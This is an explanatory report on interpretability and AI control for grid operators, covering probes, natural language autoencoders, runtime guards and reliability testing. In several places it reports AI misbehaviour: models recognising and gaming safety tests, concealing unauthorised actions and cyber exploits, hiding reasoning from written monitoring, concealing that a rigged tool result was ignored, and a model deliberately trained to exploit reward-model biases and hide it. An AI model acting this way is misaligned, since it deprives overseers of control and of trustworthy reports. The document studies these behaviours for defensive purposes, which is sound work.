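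The researchers then find a circuit by removing as much of the sparse network as they can while it still performs a simple task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well, according to a passage of the paper quoted by VentureBeat. The lead researcher's summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds that many are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. The circuits also show how the model performs a task in general, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

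According to the conference abstract, making the weights sparser makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. The lead researcher calls such sparse models extremely expensive to train and run, and thinks it unlikely that developers will ever train leading models directly this way. The tasks were also simple ones that the researchers designed by hand.

A sparse model might still be capable enough for a narrow job in a control room. But an operator would have to use the sparse model itself, because its circuits do not explain how a more capable model works, even if both give the same answers.

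A component can also serve one function in a test task and a different one elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore examines whether researchers can understand individual weights across all the text used for training. It uses language models to automate this because even a sparse network has too many weights for people to examine one by one.

### Handing the work to AI agents

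Automation is the most direct answer to the shortage of human time. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Ameisen and colleagues' largest stand-in would need about 250 working years. AI can already label features, and agents could also do much of the analysis that follows. An agent can propose a circuit, choose an activation to change, run the test, and revise its explanation if the prediction fails. It could do this for thousands of prompts at once, including the routine tokens that no researcher would bother to study.

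Using agents would remove much of the labour but not the need for better evidence. An agent that saw only the text samples in the addition study could easily make the same mistake as the researchers and repeat it across millions of features. Better agents would help by designing tests that distinguish between rival explanations. In the example of the two power lines, testing an input of 2 reveals the difference between the two circuits, and an agent can search for such inputs for much longer than a person can.

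Operators would then have to decide how far to trust the agent's explanation. If the agent runs on a model similar to the one it studies, the two may share blind spots, as models from different companies often do when they answer questions. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding from mechanistic interpretability can create false confidence, and they propose guardrails for automated work. A sensible check would be to hide some experiments from the agent and see whether its explanation predicts their results.

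### Does understanding compound?

Ameisen and colleagues hope for a "flywheel" in which better ways to divide up a network lead to discoveries, which then inspire better methods. A simple calculation gives some reason to expect gains to accelerate. If explaining a decision requires understanding ten parts, and researchers understand each part with the same, independent probability, then raising that probability from 90% to 99% raises the chance of understanding all ten from 35% to 90%. The last few labels would therefore complete far more explanations than the first few, and most of a network's decisions could remain unexplained even when 90% of its neurons are labelled.

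Researchers should also be able to reuse what they learn about a part if models use that part for many tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of its addition features in quite different contexts that require adding, and that some of its features work across languages.

Other features are less reusable. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This is another case of feature splitting, which became more pronounced as the stand-in grew. They also found most connections between features hard to understand when they looked at the whole network instead of one prompt. If understanding does compound, each new behaviour should take less work to explain than the last, and explanations of old behaviours should correctly predict what happens on new prompts.

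## What can internal monitoring do without a full explanation?

Two leading interpretability teams now put more work into tools that answer a narrow question about a model, such as whether it has recognised that it is being tested, while most of the network remains unexplained. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal, and Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later.

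### Two teams change their aims

DeepMind made the change partly out of disappointment. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that ambitious reverse-engineering had progressed less than they hoped, both in their own team and elsewhere. Reconstructions of activations still had large errors, backup components hid the effects of experiments, and most techniques struggled with agents that write long chains of reasoning. The other reason was that newer models misbehave in more interesting ways, which gives researchers real problems to test their tools on.

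The main example comes from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend), but it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference from the model's activations and ran the safety tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method did not require knowing how the model recognised a test, which nobody had worked out. In such experiments, it is difficult to rule out that changing the activations caused the bad behaviour as a side effect.

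DeepMind's team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger aim. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. But a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly plans to lie could score perfectly in a test and miss real deception. Nanda and colleagues still regard complete reverse-engineering as a reasonable bet for some researchers, and Goodfire is pursuing it, as the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues shows.

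*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know why.

Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Most leading models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers have relied on reading those steps to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Control room operators could therefore receive advice with a clear explanation that omits the reasoning that determined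 it. To catch this, developers have to examine the model's activations.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe. It takes the activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ from one layer of the model and computes

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The weights and the constant *b* belong to the probe, and the model stays unchanged. Researchers set them by running the model on texts that have some property and texts that lack it, then adjusting the weights and *b* until the probability is high for the first group and low for the second. Astral Codex Ten describes a cruder method, averaging the activations from many texts about cats and treating the result as the "cat" direction.

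Suppose a probe for "this line is near its limit" reads three activations, with weights of 4, 0 and 2 and a constant of −3. If the activations are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35, the score is 3.2 + 0 + 0.7 − 3 = 0.9, which gives a probability of 71%. Activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of −2.2 and a probability of 10%. The operator then picks an alarm threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer real cases but raises more false alarms.

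Probes add almost no computation. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 800 billion operations per token. A probe that reads 12,288 activations, the number GPT-3 passes between its layers, adds about 25,000 operations, or one part in 30 million.

The drawback of a probe is that somebody has to name the property in advance and find labelled examples of it. Like a neuron's label, a probe also shows only that the information is present, not that it affected the decision. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information, which applies to the many probing studies of the late 2010s. This matters less for an alarm than for an explanation, because a property can be a good warning sign even if the model ignores it.

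### Probes against sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team had expected sparse autoencoders to produce better monitors than plain probes, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples and so should cope better with new kinds of input. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters, in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*.

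The task was to detect whether a prompt asked for something harmful, even if the model went along with it. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested how well they generalised on another 3,850 from different sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful by quoting a harmful request but asking only, for example, how many words it had. The final test used two jailbreaks and two of these disguises that had not appeared in training.

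Plain linear probes were nearly perfect, including on new kinds of prompt. A probe using one sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

One reason is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. Plain probes also got worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for the autoencoder to find, in which case a plain probe succeeds by combining many small clues.

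The sparse autoencoders revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers corrected this before comparing the methods. Without that correction, the plain probes might have learned to detect brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which shares two authors with this study, found that simple methods could spot bad data about as well. In that paper, sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

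Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but simpler methods work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Even a good probe can miss cases unlike its training data, and two unfamiliar jailbreaks are a small sample of what attackers might try.

### Turning activations into sentences

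Researchers can only train a probe for a problem they have already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which avoids this limit by describing an activation in ordinary words.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes the list of activations *h* for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces a new list, *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average rebuilding error:

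loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

For example, let *h* be (0.6, 0.8). If the description "a line near its limit" leads to (0.7, 0.7), the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If "a weather forecast" leads to (0.9, 0.4), the error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Training therefore makes the verbaliser more likely to write the first description. The researchers don't know the right description, and this training doesn't require them to.

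This loss does not require readable English, so training could in principle produce a code that people can't read. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers later reworded finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction error rose only slightly, so the words' ordinary meanings seem to carry most of the information. The finished systems accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

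In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that number instead of the tool's, and an attribution graph supported this account. The model's own answer was right in this case, but an assistant that does the same with a power-flow simulation could give a grid operator its first guess as though the simulation had confirmed it.

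The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could describe something plausible that is not in the activation. There is much less room for this error with a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers.

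### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether these descriptions could help an investigator find a motive that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on material that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

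The investigator was an AI agent that could talk to the target and use tools. To succeed, it had to work out that the target knew about flaws in reward models and was exploiting them, not just notice the chocolate. The agent had no access to the target's training data, and the researchers also kept the invented documents out of the natural language autoencoder's training text. In earlier versions of the test, investigators had depended on the target's training data, so their tools may have mainly helped them search it for the incriminating documents.

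According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models.

That is a real improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. If attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. But attempts on the same model probably fail for similar reasons, and an investigator who did not know the answer would have to recognise the one good report among ten. The researchers also had some help from earlier work on the same model, which had located a related feature in the layer they chose to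 read, just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. In an audit of an unfamiliar model, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

### Monitoring a model in everyday use

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Monitors could also read a model's activations directly while people use it. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors, because they might catch misaligned behaviour that the model's written reasoning does not reveal. But a monitor built on the autoencoder's descriptions would be a poor primary defence, because the descriptions contain false statements and the monitor could report a deceptive plan that did not exist or miss a real one.

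Computation is another limit. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take around 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Describing a 30-token recommendation would take only about 15,000 tokens, while analyzing it with attribution graphs would take 30 to 60 hours of expert time. A developer could run probes on everything and generate written descriptions only for the cases the probes flag.

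### What false alarms mean for a control room

Suppose that one in 100,000 of an assistant's decisions contains a serious fault. A monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound decisions. The share of its alerts that are right is

(sensitivity × fault rate) / (sensitivity × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate)).

The monitor will raise, on average, 0.99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones per 100,000 decisions, so only about one alert in a thousand will be correct. The Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were correct 12% of the time, more than a hundred times as often.

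The monitor is still useful, because checking its alerts means reviewing 1% of decisions to find 99% of the faults, whereas a random 1% sample would find only 1% of them. The California operator's region receives roughly 700 outage requests a day, so the monitor would raise about seven false alarms a day, which would take 70 minutes to check at ten minutes each. Keeping staff attentive would be harder. A real fault would turn up about every 143 days, and by then staff would have correctly dismissed around a thousand alerts in a row, so few would study the next one carefully.

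A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If an independent monitor with the same error rates reviews every alert, about ten false alarms remain per 100,000 decisions, and 9% of the alerts left are correct. If the second monitor instead repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 110 remain, and fewer than 1% of alerts are correct. Two language models could easily share that many false alarms, which is another reason to prefer a physics-based simulation as the second check.

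The operator could instead demand a better monitor. For half of its alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the operator would have to run the monitor on about 300,000 sound decisions without a false alarm, which would take 14 months at 700 a day.

Confirming the 99% sensitivity is even harder. Real faults are so rare in this example that collecting 100 of them would take nearly 40 years. A vendor would have to measure sensitivity on invented faults, and the real ones might look different.

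### What operators can use

Most infrastructure operators could not install these monitors themselves, because they buy access to a model that runs on someone else's computers and receive its text but not its activations. They can ask the supplier what its monitors look for, how often the monitors raise false alarms, and whether it tells customers about alerts that concern them.

Internal monitors may reveal little about the operator's own risks. Developers build them mainly to detect misuse and deception, but an assistant that reads an incorrect line limit is not deceiving anyone. A monitor can find a mistake only if something in the network reflects it, and the assistant's activations may look the same as they would if the limit were correct.

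Outside assessors are beginning to get more access than customers have. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use. A utility could learn from them whether OpenAI's safeguards are sound in general, but not whether the model judges outage requests well.

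An operator that wants to look inside a model can run one with open weights. Anthropic has released code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models. Most of the training for the version for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, which a large utility could afford to rent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs less computing power, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear calculation at each layer to list concepts the model is representing. The lens is also available for open models, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. The operator would also need staff who can interpret the output, and might have to accept a less capable model.

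Some useful checks need no access to the model's internals. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, and they count finding a small prompt change that alters a model's behaviour predictably as a test of understanding. An operator can try this with any assistant by taking a request it approved, raising the load on one line from 80% to 99% of its limit, and resubmitting the request with nothing else changed. If the advice stays the same, the assistant is probably giving that load too little weight. The operator can also log every simulation the assistant runs and have an ordinary program compare the results with the numbers in the final advice. That program would have caught the mismatch between 491 and 492 in the arithmetic test.

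## Can a system be shown to be safe if its model cannot be explained?

A program that compares an assistant's advice with its simulation results works whether or not anyone understands the model. Engineers can build a whole system the same way, leaving the model unexplained and limiting what it can do. The alternative, testing the model until everyone is satisfied that it almost never fails, is practical for some jobs but would take hundreds of thousands of years for the most dangerous ones.

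### How long would testing take?

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is exp(−λ*T*). At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

λ = 2.996 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the controller might therefore still fail about every 333 hours. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with a single unit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met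 it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

Fixing faults as they appear does not reduce the testing time enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) extrapolated from a program that failed less often as programmers removed its bugs. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet a similar target, and the last one alone would have taken over 300,000 years of testing to appear.

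Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that if a program has run for *t* hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 is only 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. Neither paper is about AI, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what is inside the software.

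### Fleets, simulators and new versions

Testing many copies of a system at once accumulates hours faster. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows the 3/*T* rule, with *T* measured in miles instead of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

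Waymo had covered over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, so a large fleet can reach such distances. But it drove those miles on public roads, which made the public part of the test. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody could collect this evidence before releasing the cars still holds.

The miles are also evidence only about conditions like those the cars drove in. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an insurance institute's study of about 50 million earlier miles found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than for humans in Austin. Millions of ordinary miles also did not show what would happen when a blackout made hundreds of cars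 request help at the same time.

Replacing a model weakens the safety evidence gathered from the old one. Suppose 1,000 control rooms run the same controller for three months without a failure. That gives about 2.2 million hours of operation, enough to rule out a failure rate above one per 730,000 hours if the units fail independently. If the supplier then replaces the model, some of this evidence may still apply, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and they warned that even a small fix can add a fault worse than the one it removes.

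Simulation helps most with systems that make few decisions, each quick to test, such as the California grid assistant. To show that the assistant wrongly approves fewer than one request in a million, testers would need 3 million requests without such an error. At 700 a day, these would take nearly 12 years to arrive, but the software could process 3 million invented requests in about a month. Testers would also need to know the right answers, and working them out by hand at three and a half minutes each would take almost 90 years of full-time work.

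A physics-based program could supply the answers instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper from 18 years earlier and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They thought the limit was now whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that marks the answers. For example, suppose engineers see a 1% chance that their simulator omits a condition that occurs in one hour out of 10,000 and always makes the controller fail. That doubt alone adds an expected 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, a thousand times the airliner limit, and running more simulations would not reduce it.

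### A guard around the model

In runtime assurance, a complex model proposes actions, and a verified guard lets through only those that keep the equipment within its safety limits. This moves most of the burden of proof from the model to the guard, which is a much simpler program. Sharma and Pursiainen note that a 2024 ISO technical report covers such arrangements, with non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

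Consider an AI controller that moves load between neighbouring power lines to relieve congestion. One line is carrying 6 megawatts (MW) and can carry 10. The voltage at its far end is 98% of normal and must stay above 95%, and each extra megawatt lowers it by 0.4 percentage points. If something goes wrong, a simple backup controller can reduce the load, but it needs two minutes, in which demand might grow by 0.5 MW. The guard works like this:

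1. It reads the line's flow and voltage from the sensors.
2. The AI proposes moving 5 MW onto the line.
3. The guard calculates the worst result before the backup could act. The flow would be 6 + 5 + 0.5 = 11.5 MW, and the voltage 98 − 0.4 × 5.5 = 95.8%.
4. The voltage is acceptable but the flow is not, so the guard blocks the action.
5. The AI proposes 3 MW instead. The worst result is now 9.5 MW and 96.6%, so the guard lets the action through.
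6. If the AI sends nothing acceptable in time, or the flow drifts towards the limit, the guard hands control to the backup.

The guard has to allow for the backup's delay. Moving 3.8 MW would bring the line to 9.8 MW, which is within the limit, but by the time the backup acted, the flow could exceed the limit at 10.3 MW. The guard therefore has to step in while the backup can still keep the line safe.

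The guard never uses the AI's reasons. It is also simple enough that it might have no faults, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) see advantages in estimating the probability of this directly. Suppose the AI proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 hours, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the guard has any fault. Even if a faulty guard let every unsafe proposal through, the expected rate of unsafe actions would be 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one in about 11 years. Showing the same rate by testing the AI alone would take 34 years without a failure. With the guard, engineers only have to confirm the AI's rate of one in 1,000 hours, which takes about four months at one site. They can repeat that test for each new version.

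### What gets past the guard

A guard can approve an unsafe transfer if its inputs are wrong. If the sensor reports 6 MW when the line is carrying 8 MW, the guard approves the 3 MW transfer and the flow rises to 11 MW. A wrong limit in the operator's records has the same effect. A second sensor helps if it does not share the first one's fault.

The guard also checks only for hazards that somebody wrote down. In this example, it would let the AI send power to a line where a repair crew is working, because its rules cover only voltage and flow. Engineers can add a rule for crews once they think of it, but a long list of rules makes the guard harder to verify.

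Actions that are each within the limits can still add up to harm. Suppose 20 batteries, each with its own AI and guard, may each draw up to 2 MW, and all of them start charging at full power when the price of electricity drops. Their transformer can carry 30 MW but now has to carry 40, even though every local guard worked correctly. A guard on the transformer would catch this case, but the same problem can recur between transformers that belong to different companies. Guards can also cause trouble by acting together. If one voltage dip makes hundreds of them hand control to backups that all cut load, the grid suddenly has too much power.

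A language model that gives advice is harder to guard because its output may not contain a definite action. For example, "This request is routine" includes no figure in megawatts to check. The operator could get around this by running the power-flow simulation on every request, including those the assistant labels routine.

### Permissions, reversible actions and manual control

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread. Their measures include narrow permissions, ways to undo changes, and points where a person must give approval. Amazon's Kiro instead inherited an engineer's broad permissions.

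Limits on speed are particularly useful when nobody can predict the model's behaviour. If a controller may move at most 1 MW every five minutes, it can move no more than 6 MW in half an hour. If the line has 8 MW to spare and staff reliably notice trouble within half an hour, even the worst possible sequence of moves will not overload it. However, such a controller would react too slowly to balance the grid from second to second.

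Whether an action can be reversed depends on its consequences as well as the command. An operator can reclose a breaker, but that does not repair a transformer that overheated while the breaker was open. Permissions should therefore account for what is connected to the equipment that day.

Manual control is the last resort, and it works only if enough people can still do the job. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that systems with more autonomy are acceptable only where people can monitor them, interrupt them and take over in time. A utility can measure how quickly its staff take over by switching its AI off on a quiet day, but a drill at one site is weak evidence of what would happen if every site had to switch at once.

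### Proving things about networks and about ordinary code

Researchers can also try to prove that a network itself never produces a dangerous output. The simplest method tracks the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose a tiny controller has an input *x* between 0 and 2 and adds up two neurons to decide how many megawatts to move:

*n*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 1)

*n*₂ = ReLU(1 − *x*)

Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their ranges gives a maximum of 2 MW, which is too high for an engineer to prove that the output stays below 1.5 MW. But the two neurons are never active together. If the engineer treats *x* above 1 and *x* below 1 as separate cases, the output never exceeds 1 MW in either, and the proof succeeds. Two neurons have up to four on-off combinations, and 300 neurons have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but in the worst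 case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 neurons, or about 13,000 parameters. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for a narrow property, such as that tiny changes to one particular picture do not change its label. A language model with 400 billion parameters is about 30 million times as large as each drone network. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could verify that a model's advice is safe, because nobody has a formula for "this advice is safe".

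The guard is far easier to verify, because it is ordinary code and its safety property is a pair of inequalities. Proofs about code used to take a great deal of labor. Proving that some 8,700 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, met their specification took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, a guard of 200 lines would take nearly six months of one person's work. Language models have reduced this labor because they can now write much of the proof. A separate program checks every step, so engineers do not have to trust the model that wrote it, but they still have to read the statement it proves and decide whether that is what they wanted.

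Littlewood and Strigini's main reservation about proof in 1993 was that it applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. This remains true even if proofs become easier to produce. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its first requirement is a precise claim. As the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the line controller, the claim might be that it will not push any line in one district beyond its flow or voltage limits. That depends on several smaller claims:

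| Claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks every action that would break a limit | Machine-checked proof | Whether the formulas describe the real line |
| The backup can keep the line within its limits | Proof and simulation | Demand that grows faster than expected |
| The sensors are accurate | Calibration and duplicate sensors | A fault that affects both |
| The recorded limits are correct | Engineering surveys | Changes since the last survey |
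| Staff can run the lines by hand | Timed drills | Several sites needing help at once |

None of these five claims is about how the model works, but they can still leave considerable doubt. If engineers are 95% confident in each and the doubts are independent, they should be only 77% confident that all of them hold. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) would state such doubts as probabilities, so that everyone can see where the argument is weakest.

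The safety case for the outage assistant is weaker. If the operator simulates every request, it can make a similar argument about overloaded lines. For everything else in the advice, such as whether a procedure applies, the operator has to rely on test results and on analysts to notice mistakes.

### Does safety need an explanation?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would ask why the line controller needs an opaque model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends models that people can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures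 in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

The line controller works with loads, voltages and temperatures, so Rudin's advice suits it well. A utility should at least try a rule list before it buys a neural network, and should keep the guard either way. The advice is harder to apply to the outage assistant, because no short list of rules can read a request written in free text and compare it with a shelf of manuals. As a compromise, the language model could extract ten facts from each request, such as the line and the dates, and readable rules could make the decision. Rudin's warning about typing errors applies too. If the model gets each fact wrong 1% of the time, nearly 10% of requests will contain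 a mistake, although an analyst can check ten facts against a form fairly quickly.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers understanding far more urgent for very capable systems. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* said he was "very concerned" about deploying them without better interpretability and called total ignorance of how they work "basically unacceptable". He did not say that nobody should deploy them, and he opposed making interpretability tests a legal requirement at that stage. One of his arguments is that developers cannot fully set limits on the behaviour of an opaque model. They can for the line controller, because the guard limits its behaviour from outside. The argument is much stronger for a language model that can give bad advice in ways nobody has listed, and stronger still for an agent that might look for a way around its guard.

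Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott agree that such systems need safeguards but think reverse-engineering is the wrong way to get them. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they doubt that anyone can reduce a model of several terabytes to an explanation that fits in a paragraph. A summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules. Their argument from size hardly applies to a small controller with 13,000 parameters. It is a serious objection to explaining everything a language model might do but a weaker one to explaining a single answer, which may depend on a small part of the network. Their preferred methods have the same trouble with rare cases as other internal monitors.

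Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda instead treats it as one layer of defence among several. Behavioural tests and internal evidence are both unreliable, because models can answer deceptively and today's interpretability tools have errors and gaps. An imperfect internal check is still useful if it catches problems that the other layers miss. Nanda expects neither behavioural testing nor interpretability to be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people, but allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

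Nanda's position fits the outage assistant best. Its operator can combine simulation, narrow permissions, human review and whatever internal monitoring the supplier offers. The line controller's safety case works without internal monitoring. For an agent with wide authority over a grid, neither the guards nor the interpretability tools described so far would support a convincing safety case. That leaves the choice Littlewood and Strigini described, between keeping the system out of service and openly accepting a weaker safety claim as a political decision about risk.

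### What would go wrong anyway

Suppose researchers could explain every model completely. Many of the structural failures in earlier sections would still be possible:

| Failure | Would a full explanation have prevented it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis stuck waiting for remote staff | No, Waymo found the cause without one | Capacity for a citywide surge |
| The selling spiral of 2010 | No, the fund's selling rule fits in one sentence | A pause that covers the whole market |
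| The CrowdStrike crash | No, engineers could already read the code | Staged release |
| Several tools using one wrong line limit | No, each tool would be working as explained | An independent measurement |
| A blind spot in a model that many operators share | Possibly, if someone looked for it in time | A different kind of backup |
| Staff who can no longer do the work by hand | No | Regular practice |

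A full explanation would still let one team find a shared blind spot for every operator, and let analysts check the actual reasons behind a piece of advice. But it might also encourage managers to take more risk, as the backup seal did on Challenger. A utility that understood its assistant perfectly could more easily justify leaving vacancies unfilled and running its lines closer to their limits, and so could its neighbours.

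## What pushes operators to adopt AI early, and what do the rules require?

A utility that runs its lines closer to their limits keeps the money it saves, but a regional blackout also hurts its neighbours and their customers. Economists call this harm to others an externality. It can lead operators to hand more work to AI than they would if they decided together, even when each one calculates correctly.

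### A payoff example

Suppose ten grid operators can each hand up to five tasks to AI. The first task saves an operator $10 million a year, and the next four save $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. Every task that any operator hands over adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a grid-wide failure. Such a failure would cost the operators $10 billion, split equally among them. The expected cost of handing over one more task is therefore

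0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million a year.

Each task handed to AI costs the group $5 million, but the operator making the decision bears only a tenth of that, or $0.5 million. Even the fifth task saves the operator more than $0.5 million, so each operator hands over all five. If the operators decided together, they would stop after three, because the fourth task saves only $4 million.

| Tasks each operator hands over | Savings per operator | Expected failure cost per operator | Net gain |
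|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $24 million | $15 million | $9 million |
| 5 | $30 million | $25 million | $5 million |

No operator can fix this alone, because one that went back from five tasks to three would lose $6 million in savings and reduce its own expected failure cost by only $1 million.

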